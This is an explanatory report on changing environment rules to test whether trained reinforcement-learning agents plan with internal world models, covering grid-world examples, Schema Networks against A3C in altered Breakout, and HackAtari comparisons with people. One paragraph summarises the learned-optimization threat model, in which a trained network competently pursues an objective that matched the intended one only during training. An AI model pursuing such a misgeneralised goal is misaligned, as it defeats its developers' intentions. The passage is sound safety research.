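# Changing an environment's rules to test whether a trained agent plans with an internal world model

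## What the tests change and what they ask

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In a rule-change test, researchers wait until the agent has finished training, then change how its environment responds to its actions while keeping the goal the same. They may swap the effects of the left and right controls, strengthen gravity, or wall off an open corridor. They then record whether the agent still reaches the goal and, if it fails at first, whether it recovers.

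These tests are meant to show whether an agent has an internal model of how its world works and whether it plans with that model. Researchers disagree about how much the results reveal. Some take failure after a small change as a sign that the agent had only memorised what to do. Others argue that an agent that still performs well after a change must have a model. Still others argue that behaviour cannot settle the question, because agents that work very differently inside can act alike. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact account of what a test changes and of what "model" and "planning" mean.

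### A world of eight squares

The standard description of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A simple example is a three-by-three grid with a solid block in the centre, which leaves a ring of eight squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the goal is the middle square on the right. The MDP for this grid has a set of states (the eight positions) and a set of actions (up, down, left, right). Its transition dynamics, written T(s'|s,a), give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. Every probability here is 0 or 1, so moving right from the start always leads to the bottom middle square, and moving into a wall always leaves the agent in place. The reward R is 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

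A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the value of a policy as the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

V(s) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ]

With γ at 0.9, the short way round the ring (right, right, up) is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the long way (up, up, right, right, down) is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. So the best policy starts by going right.

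### Having a model, using it, correcting it

An agent can arrive at that policy by two quite different methods. A model-free agent learns to map situations to actions or values, and has no separate component built to predict the world. Q-learning, the textbook case, keeps a table of values Q(s,a) and after every step corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[ R(s') + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

Here η is a learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. T does not appear in the formula, so the dynamics affect the table only through the states s' that happened to follow the agent's actions. After training, the table holds 0.81 for "right" in the starting state and 0.66 for "up", and the agent takes the action with the larger number.

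A model-based agent learns estimates of T and R and works out its choice from them. In each state it picks the action with the highest value of

Σ T̂(s'|s,a) [ R̂(s') + γV̂(s') ]

where the hats mark the agent's own estimates and the sum runs over possible next states. In practice it often does this by simulating possible futures from where it stands.

Adding a wall between the bottom middle square and the bottom right one changes only two entries of T, "right" from one side of the wall and "left" from the other. But it also changes the best action at the start square, one step before the wall. A model-based agent that corrects its two entries can compute this at once. The agent with the table has to relearn several values, each of which depends on others further along. Carvalho and colleagues say the main advantage of models when a route closes is that a local change in the world requires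 only a local change in the model, even though it affects stored values widely.

These labels describe how someone built an agent, but they do not establish what it learned in training. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu's broad definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That is too broad here, since it would include a record of only the environment's current state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require an approximation of the transition function whose error stays below some bound. In this stricter sense, a world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the results of its possible actions, whether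 or not that information is in a separate component.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They deliberately do not require a purpose-built model, and they report that a model-free agent meets all three conditions in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

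Three claims about an agent are easily confused: that it has a world model, that it plans with the model, and that it updates the model when the world changes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns against conflating the first two, because a model describes what would happen, whereas a planner chooses what to do. Anyone who conflates them cannot tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics in the model or from a wrong objective or poor search in the planner. Agents can also have a model available and fail to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports this failure, as its title states, in agents with access to a simulator.

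An experiment by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, isolates the third claim. They trained a predictor for each of four simulated control tasks and let a planner choose actions by comparing predicted futures. Then they changed the dynamics in eight ways, for instance by altering how motor commands map to movement or by delaying their effect. With the predictor frozen, the planner reached an average score of 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the predictor kept learning from the new transitions, the average best score rose to 0.678, even though the visual system and the component that scores outcomes did not change. The frozen agent still used a model to plan every decision, but that model had been accurate for the old dynamics and was not updated after the change.

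*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) counts an agent as having adapted to changed rewards only if information from one small area alters its choices in places it has not recently visited. A similar test on the ring would let the agent bump into the new wall a few times from the bottom middle square and then return it to the start. A Q-learner will go right again because nothing has yet corrected its entry for the start square, while a planner with an updated model will go up. If the agent may instead explore the whole ring for as long as it likes, the test can't show whether it has a model, because most learning algorithms will eventually find the new route with or without one.

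AI safety researchers have their own reason to ask whether a trained agent searches over plans. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it keeps water in without running a search. They worry that a trained network might search using an objective that matched the intended one only during training, and so competently pursue the wrong goal once conditions change. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimizing system by its outcomes, as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances. Flint does not try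 to separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. The definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is closer still to a rule-change test, because it counts a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to have different effects. After a rule change, a system may meet one of these definitions but not another. A planner with an outdated model keeps searching but misses its target, while a system with no internal search might still reach its target.

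### Which part of the process changes

Researchers have altered environments in many ways, and only some of the alterations touch T.

| Change | What it alters in the MDP | In the ring of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed controls | T, in nearly every state | "Right" moves the agent left |
| Altered physics (gravity, speed, friction) | T, in nearly every state | The floor is icy and moves sometimes go astray |
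| Blocked or opened passage | T, in a few states | A wall closes the bottom row |
| New layout | The arrangement at the start; T stays the same | The solid block and the goal stand elsewhere |
| Recoloured objects | The observation the agent receives | The goal is blue where it used to be green |
| Changed rewards | R | A different square pays |

The first three rows are rule changes as long as the reward stays the same. Zhang and colleagues designed their eight changes to alter only the transitions, keeping the states, actions, observations, score, starting conditions and episode length the same. Such isolated changes are unusual. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation by what varies in them. The starting state, which includes the layout, varied in 76% of them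 and the dynamics in 35%, but only one environment varied the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues attributed this to convenience, because rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

Most of the literature on agents that "generalise" is about something other than rule changes. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that even the well-known variants of the arcade game Breakout change where objects are but not how they move. Reward changes also need to be kept separate from rule changes, because an agent can handle some of them without simulating anything, by using a successor representation, a stored table of how often it will visit each state in future.

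### When a new layout looks like a new rule

The table does not show that the wall in the bottom row could count as either a rule change or a layout change, depending on what the state includes. If the state is just the agent's position, T has changed, because moving right from the bottom middle square used to take the agent to another square and now leaves it where it is. If the state also records where the walls are, T has not changed. It always included the rule that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, and the new wall only creates a state that had not come up before.

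An agent trained on a single layout has no evidence to choose between these descriptions, because its experience fits the general rule about walls and a list of what each move does in each of eight squares equally well. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They split the state into a context c, which stays fixed for an episode (a layout, say), and a part that varies. Training covers only some contexts, so many MDPs remain consistent with the agent's evidence afterwards. At test time the agent is in one of them and cannot tell which. A fully observed environment therefore becomes, in effect, a partially observed one, and the missing information is about the rules.

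In their demonstration, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing one point for each mistake. After training with a standard model-free method, the agent gave the same label at every step, so if its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. A variant that eliminated wrong labels and tried the remaining ones did no better in training but clearly better on new pictures. The environment's rules stayed the same throughout, but the trained policy had no way to handle being wrong about them.

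Failure on a changed layout is therefore often weak evidence that an agent lacks a world model. An agent that trained on one layout and fails on a second may have had a perfectly accurate model of the first. It may never have seen evidence that would distinguish a general rule ("walls stop you") from a fact about one layout ("this square is a dead end"). The obvious remedy is to train on varied layouts. In the game suite Procgen, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, agents train on 200 generated levels of a game and are tested on the full range of levels.

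### What the agent has to go on

Even if the layout problem is solved and the experimenter has changed only T, what a result can show still depends on the information the agent receives. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares on ice. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing "right" gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice worsens until the chosen direction succeeds only a quarter of the time, "right" drops to 30% and "left" rises to 70%. A mouse that learns of the change before it settles on a policy should switch. If the change comes afterwards and the mouse is unaware of it, the mouse will still go right, however well it plans. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat these as different kinds of intervention.

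*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for environments that change, lets the experimenter choose how much the agent is told about a change. In its version of Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery squares, the agent may be told only that something has changed, told the size of the change as well, or told nothing. The toolkit can also give a planner a copy of the environment to simulate with. Unless the agent is told the size of the change, that copy still follows the old rules, so the experimenter can deliberately give the planner an outdated model. Other tests give no signal by design, including the reward-change test in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023).

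An agent that isn't told the rules have changed can still find out by acting, if the test gives it time. With the controls of the ring reversed, "right" at the start square pushes the agent into the outer wall. A fixed policy that looks only at the present position will keep pushing there indefinitely, and so will a planner that never revises its model. An agent that registers what happened has the information it needs to adapt after one move. The result therefore depends on whether the test allows a second move and whether the agent remembers the first. The common label "zero-shot" doesn't specify either. Kirk and colleagues use it for tests with no further training in the new environment, but they allow the policy to take the whole history of the episode as input, so a network with memory can adapt during the episode. Zhu notes that history is useful even to an agent that observes the state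 completely, because past transitions help to identify the dynamics.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, and which adapt only through the record of recent interaction they receive as input. After a rule change, part of that record describes the old rules and can mislead the agent, so a longer record may make it perform worse. Run and Ding argue that a good average score cannot show that such an agent has adapted, and call for measuring its recovery after the change and its sensitivity to outdated evidence.

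If the weights may change during the test, success is weaker evidence about the agent as it was before the test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish sharply between a policy and the process that trains it. A thermostat does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a frozen policy generally does not meet their definition of an agent, but the policy together with its training process does. Banning weight updates would be unfair to some planners, because a model-based agent may need them to correct its predictor, as the one in *JEPA-TTT* did. But if a policy recovers only after long retraining, the recovery mainly shows that its training algorithm works.

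## The view that failure shows a memorised policy: the Breakout experiments

One of the clearest arguments from failure concerns Breakout, an arcade game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns a reward for each brick the ball destroys and loses points when the ball drops past the paddle. In 2017 Kansky and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Vicarious, trained two kinds of agent to play the game, their own Schema Network and a model-free agent called A3C. They then raised the paddle by a few pixels, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and tested the agents without further training. The Schema Network kept scoring well, while A3C mostly did badly.

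They reasoned that the altered games share the dynamics of the original, since the ball bounces as before and the controls still move the paddle. An agent that had learned these dynamics could in theory play the altered games perfectly by planning with what it already knew. A3C could not play them, so Kansky and colleagues concluded that it had never learned how actions control the paddle and how the paddle controls the ball. Vicarious put it more bluntly in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post on its website, describing the seemingly intelligent behaviour of such agents as "stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues".

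This argument is good but limited. An agent that understands the game and one that has learned a reaction to every familiar screen would both score highly on the original game. The altered games can distinguish them because they require different actions under the same rules. The experiment also has a positive control, an agent known to plan with a model, and that agent passes.

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is a training method that Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several copies of the agent play in parallel and train a shared neural network. The network takes the screen as input and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. When an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes that action more likely.

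### How a Schema Network works

The Schema Network receives a list of entities rather than raw pixels. An entity can be anything a vision system can track, and in the Breakout experiments each pixel of each object was a separate entity. All entities have the same set of on/off attributes. Kansky and colleagues used 53 attributes to mark what an entity was part of: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, and one each for walls and the ball. Other on/off variables record position.

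A schema is a small rule that predicts one attribute of one entity, or a reward, at the next time step. It has a list of preconditions and fires only if all of them hold, which makes it a logical AND. In one of Vicarious's examples, the paddle will move left if the player chooses "left" and there is empty space on that side. Several schemas can predict the same outcome, and it is enough for one of them to fire. If none of them predicts that an entity will move, a default called a self-transition keeps it where it is. The rule for a position variable is therefore

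on at the next step = (schema 1 fires) OR (schema 2 fires) OR … OR (on now, and no schema moves the entity)

The transition dynamics T(s'|s,a) are the product of these probabilities over all entities and attributes. The OR keeps the different causes of an event separate, so the agent can reason backwards from the event to each cause.

Schemas are also templates, so a rule the agent learns once about an entity and its near neighbours applies at every screen position and time step. For example, a rule about the ball meeting the paddle, learned with the paddle at one height, also applies when the paddle is at another height.

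To learn the schemas, the program turns its experience into a large table of ones and zeros. Each row lists the attributes of one entity and its neighbours at one moment, and a separate column y records whether the attribute of interest was on a step later. The program looks for a set of schemas W that predicts y with few errors and few preconditions:

minimise (1/D) · |y − f(X)| + C · |W|

Here X is the table, D is its number of rows, f(X) is what the schemas predict, |W| counts their preconditions, and C sets the price of complexity. Finding the best possible set is too slow except in very small environments. Kansky and colleagues therefore add schemas one at a time by linear programming, a standard way of minimising a sum under linear constraints. A made-up example for the event "the paddle moves left" shows the idea:

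| "Left" chosen | Space on the left is empty | Ball is near | Paddle moved left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The program picks an event that no existing schema predicts, say the one in the top row. It then looks for a schema that predicts this event and as many other unexplained events as possible, without ever predicting an event that did not happen. If x is a row and w is a schema, both written as ones and zeros, then (1 − x)·w counts the preconditions that the row fails to meet. This count must be zero for the chosen event and at least one for every "no" row. A schema that requires all three conditions would miss the second row, and one that requires only "left" would wrongly predict the event in the third. A schema that requires "left" and empty space gets all four rows right. The program then drops any unnecessary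 preconditions, adds the schema to its collection and starts again with another unexplained event. The method can't handle contradictory data, so the researchers removed cases in which the same input had led to different results.

The agent applies its schemas repeatedly to look a fixed number of steps ahead. A forward pass marks every reward that might be reachable under some choice of actions. This pass overestimates what is reachable, because it can treat mutually exclusive events as jointly possible, such as the ball being in two places at once. So the planner takes the soonest marked reward, assumes it will occur, and works backwards through the schemas that could cause it to find a consistent sequence of actions. If there is no such sequence, it tries the next reward. Once it finds a reward it can reach, it also looks for ways to avoid as many penalties as possible. The agent then carries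 out the actions and plans again.

This is clearly planning by the definition Bush and colleagues use. The agent never learns a separate policy. Even during training, it explores by planning with the schemas it has found so far, and makes an occasional random move.

### The altered games and the scores

Kansky and colleagues trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout, a smaller version of the game, and A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard version. They then tested both on four variants with no further training:

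- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** there is one group of bricks, which vanishes when the ball hits any of them and reappears somewhere else at random.
- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air.

A fifth test, half negative bricks, used a separate training game in which bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one. The negative bricks appeared in random places during training. In the test, all the positive bricks were on one side and all the negative ones on the other, so an agent that had learned which colours add points should aim for the positive side.

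The table gives average scores per episode with their standard deviations. One version of A3C received only the screen as input, and the other also received information about the entities.

| Game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
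| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The Schema Networks did about as well on the first two variants as on the standard game, which was also new to them because they had trained on Mini Breakout. They were almost perfect in juggling, where the best possible score is zero. The researchers also averaged the screen over whole games with the middle wall and found that the networks kept the ball clear of the wall most of the time, which is better evidence of aiming than the score alone.

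A3C averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 20, so it did quite well in some episodes and terribly in others. One would not expect such varied results from an agent that had stopped working.

The half negative bricks result is the weakest, although it was meant to be the most direct test of whether the agents had learned causes. Schema Networks scored 4.22 points more than the better form of A3C, a gap of less than one standard deviation for either. In an earlier draft of the paper, Kansky and colleagues reported 6.34 for Schema Networks, almost the same as the 5.95 for the screen-only A3C, while the A3C with entities scored −1.75. Schema Networks had a different training game in the draft. The description of A3C's training is much the same in both versions, yet the form of A3C that scored higher in the draft scored lower in the later version. In both versions, Kansky and colleagues conclude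 in the same words that A3C had no preference for either side and scored near zero, which was not true of the screen-only agent in the draft.

### Mostly new layouts, not new rules

Most of these are layout changes, as the previous section defined them. Raising the paddle, adding a wall and sorting the bricks by colour all rearrange objects that obey the same rules as before. Juggling adds more balls. Random target is harder to classify, because hitting one brick now destroys a whole group, and destroyed bricks come back. This changes the transition dynamics, although Kansky and colleagues count it among the games with shared dynamics. It probably did the Schema Networks little harm, because the ball's path to the next brick was still predictable and their planner aims for the soonest reward.

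The draft also mentions a variant with moving obstacles, which Kansky and colleagues set apart because it needed additional training to adapt to the new dynamics. They give no zero-shot scores for it. This variant changes the rules themselves, which the other results don't test. A Schema Network can play a new layout at once because its old model is still correct. If the physics changes, its model is outdated, and it may fail however well it plans. Other researchers have since built versions of Breakout that change the physics, such as those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), where the ball drifts sideways or gravity pulls on it.

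The problem that Ghosh and colleagues described applies here because these are layout changes. In A3C's training game the paddle was always at the same height, so even an accurate model of that game could have tied the bounce to that height and failed once the paddle was higher. The Schema Network learns the more general rule because its designers built it to describe objects relative to their neighbours. A3C's failure is therefore reasonable evidence that it wasn't using a general rule about paddles and balls, but it doesn't establish that A3C had no world model.

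### How fair was the comparison?

The most serious gap in the main results is the lack of a score for A3C on standard Breakout. Without one, readers cannot tell whether its performance fell, or by how much. Vicarious said the agent achieved "expert scores" on the original game but gave no number.

It is also unclear whether 200,000 frames were enough. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), A3C reached a perfect Breakout score within 30 million frames, 150 times as many. That was a different version of the game, and Vicarious's may well have been easier to learn. Kansky and colleagues said that both agents had converged in the half negative bricks experiment, but that A3C converged less reliably than Schema Networks on Mini Breakout. If an agent has only partly learned a game, its failure on a variant shows little about what it would have learned with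 more practice.

The A3C scores for the four main variants average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network scores average all five. This favours A3C, so it cannot explain why A3C lost. But each of those A3C scores comes from only two trained networks.

Trouble recognising objects can't fully explain A3C's lower scores. The Schema Networks were given a list of objects while A3C had to find them in the pixels, so Kansky and colleagues gave the second version of A3C 34 extra image channels. Four showed what kind of object each pixel belonged to, and 30 showed the parts of the paddle. The extra channels raised the average score with the offset paddle by about 10 points and the juggling score by about 22, but they made little difference to the other two variants, and A3C never came close to the Schema Networks.

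This doesn't show that A3C failed because it lacked a model or planning, since the Schema Network differs from it in several ways at once. The Schema Network learns to predict, it plans, and it assumes from the start that the same rule holds everywhere on the screen. Finding out which of these mattered would take agents that the experiment didn't include, such as a model-free one that sees every object's position relative to the paddle, or a planner without the built-in assumption. The experiment did include Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C that adds new networks to old ones to carry learning from one game to the next. These needed considerable extra training to cope with the middle wall, while the Schema Networks needed none. But Progressive Networks are also model-free, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered either.

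Vicarious ran a similar test on its own version of Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and hides behind bunkers. This time Vicarious did report A3C's score on the original game, and added an agent that moves at random:

| Game | A3C | Schema Networks | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 | 46.5 | −8.65 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 | 45.4 | −9.19 |
| Two aliens | 6.06 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
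| One alien | 6.94 | 9.7 | 7.45 |

With the bunkers moved, A3C lost about a fifth of its score but still did far better than random play, so it had probably learned something that carries over. Schema Networks lost almost nothing and kept their advantage. In the game with one alien, random play beat A3C and came close to Schema Networks, so that variant is of little use for distinguishing planners from other agents. The Breakout results don't include scores for random play, so we can't tell which of those variants have the same problem.

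### Failures of vision

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained A3C on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302. They then changed only the background, adding a rectangle, a moving square, green lines or diagonal stripes, none of which affected the ball. The agent's score dropped to between 0 and 3. By the reasoning of the Breakout argument, this drop would seem to prove that the agent had memorised a policy.

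They then trained a separate network to translate each altered frame back into an ordinary one, and let the same agent play from the translated frames. Without further training, the agent scored between 300 and 362. It had kept what it learned about playing Breakout, but could not apply it to the altered frames. The recovery doesn't show that the agent had a world model, because a memorised policy would also recover once the familiar frames returned. But a planner that relied on the same vision would presumably have failed on the altered frames too, so a near-total failure is not necessarily evidence about whether an agent plans.

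The same trick would not have been enough for A3C to cope with the middle wall, which really does block the ball. But the problem that the trick corrects might account for part of A3C's difficulty there, and we can't tell from a low score how much.

In their 2022 study *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues used the game variants included on the original Atari cartridges. They trained a model-free agent on default Breakout for 200 million steps, then compared its score on each variant with that of a specialist trained on that variant for just as long. One rule change lets the ball pass through bricks instead of bouncing off them. With only that change, the default agent reached 82% of the specialist's score. It reached only 9% when the bricks were invisible but behaved as usual, and 55% when the paddle was a quarter narrower.

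The agent coped well when the physics changed but badly when the bricks became invisible. Invisible bricks did not make the game itself much harder, since the specialist scored 247 with them, against 265 for the default agent on the ordinary game. The agent could also handle the new physics without understanding it, because keeping the paddle under the ball works whether or not bricks stop the ball. How much an agent's score falls therefore depends heavily on whether its learned behaviour happens to suit the new game, which has little to do with whether it has a world model.

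### Better evidence for a fixed habit

Some later experiments support Kansky and colleagues more convincingly than their own did. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so that they could stop it at any point, change it and start it again. They tested two agents trained with PPO, another model-free method. One had trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points. The other had trained for 50 million and averaged 777 out of a possible 864, so it could clearly play the game.

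Both agents handled balls launched at angles they might never have met in training, except for a horizontal launch, after which the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle. The second agent was more reliable. Next, the researchers removed all but one brick from a column. A player who knocks out that last brick opens a tunnel to the space above the wall, where the ball can bounce and destroy many bricks quickly. Observers had credited Breakout agents with learning this strategy, but neither agent aimed for the nearly finished tunnel. Wherever it was, the first kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen and the second kept sending it up the centre.

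This result is more telling than a low score in an altered game, because the rules were the same, the screen looked much the same, and the agents were good players. Yet, unlike a planner such as the Schema Network, they showed no sign of choosing shots for their consequences. Their success with new launch angles does rule out the crudest version of the view, that such agents merely replay a fixed sequence of moves. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, repeated both tests with similar results. They argue that claims about what an agent has learned can't be tested unless researchers can intervene in the game like this.

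*Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (2018) describes a comparable failure in Pong. Halving the size of the opponent's paddle makes the game much easier to win, but a model-free agent that had mastered the original game dropped to −21, the lowest possible score. It needed about 5 million steps to adapt, as many as it had taken to learn the original game. Networks trained to predict the game's next frames and rewards needed fewer than 3,000 samples to adapt. This fits the idea that a model is easier to correct than a policy, though it measures how fast the networks adapted, not how well an agent would have played by planning with them.

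### A planner that runs out of plans

In *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) came closest to replicating the Schema Network. They wrote their own version, which predicts changes from one frame to the next, and trained it on Breakout. It did about as well with two balls as with one, without extra training, which agrees with the juggling result. They did not rerun the other variants.

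Their agent also failed in some episodes of the ordinary game. It cleared part of the wall and then got stuck. The remaining bricks were too far away for it to foresee a reward within the number of steps it could look ahead, so it had nothing to plan for. Someone who watched only the score might conclude that the agent had memorised the opening of the game, but it was planning with a model of the game.

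It may also be a mistake to assume that A3C lacked a model because nobody built one in. Vicarious tested Schema Networks on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, as well, and argued that an algorithm can solve unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles only by modelling the game's dynamics. It presented this as a reason to expect model-free agents to fall short. But Bush and colleagues later found evidence of planning inside a model-free Sokoban agent. If Vicarious was right that solving unfamiliar puzzles requires a model, then model-free training can produce one.

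## Altered Atari games and the human comparison

A wall across the middle of Breakout makes the game harder for anyone, so an agent's lower score could mean that it never understood the game or only that the new version is more difficult. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a group based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to avoid this ambiguity by changing Atari games in ways that should make them easier. Removing a danger, for example, should not lower the score of an agent that has learned the skills the game requires. When the score collapses anyway, the researchers argue, the agent must have been relying on a shortcut, a cue that happened to coincide with the right action during training.

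Earlier tests had mostly made games harder. The designers of the original Atari cartridges meant the extra modes to challenge people who had mastered the basic game. Farebrother and colleagues tried a few of these modes in 2018 and argued that a model-free agent can carry its skill over to a new mode if its training includes regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The Breakout variants that Rusu and colleagues tested belong to a set of 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Across that set, the agents' success depended heavily on how the changes combined. The ToyBox researchers could make gentler changes only because they had rebuilt Breakout from scratch.

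### How to freeze an opponent in Pong

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the Darmstadt group alters the console's memory while a game runs. Numbered memory cells hold the positions, speeds and colours of the game's objects. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into all of them turns every car black. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced the group's toolkit for making such changes, with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 the toolkit had more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

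In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the first to score 21 points wins. The opponent moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below. The "lazy enemy" variation makes the opponent stand still after it has returned the ball. At each step, the toolkit reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. If the value is positive, the ball is heading for the agent, and the toolkit holds the opponent's paddle in place by writing its previous height back into memory. Once the agent hits the ball, the value is no longer positive and the opponent moves normally again. The game stores the opponent's height in both cell 21 and cell 50, but it recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.

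This is a rule change, since the opponent is part of the environment and now moves differently. But the ball moves as before, the controls and the reward are the same, and a player who watches the ball can ignore the opponent while the ball approaches.

A model-free agent trained with PPO on the screen's pixels averaged 18 in ordinary Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, and −15 against the lazy opponent. The researchers think this is because the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball so closely that an agent can learn to return the ball by matching that paddle's height, which fails as soon as the paddle stops. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, would not have exposed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game.

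### The agents, the people and the scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* covers six kinds of agent that play from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which uses a larger network than the standard one. All are model-free and had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The researchers then tested them on 17 games and their variations with no further training. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds. The main text gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the appendix lists 32.

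The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practised their game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers kept the data of 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. The main text also mentions 134 participants, which is not explained in the appendix.

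To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score of an agent that moves at random:

change = [ (new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score) ] / |old score − old random score|

A value of −100% means that a player has become no better than random. Random play in Pong scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of about −85%. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, which reduced its margin by only 10%. People's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which increased their margin by about 55%, though they still lost badly.

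The table shows average scores before and after ten of the changes. The grouping follows this report's definitions.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | | | |
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
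| River Raid: shooting only when unavoidable | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| **Dangers removed** | | | |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| **Layout** | | | |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
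| **Colour** | | | |
| Boxing: red player | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where two police cars replace two of the banks, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel agents generally did even worse. One of those ten games appears to be Bowling with only the top two pins, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 but was below the 90 scored by random play.

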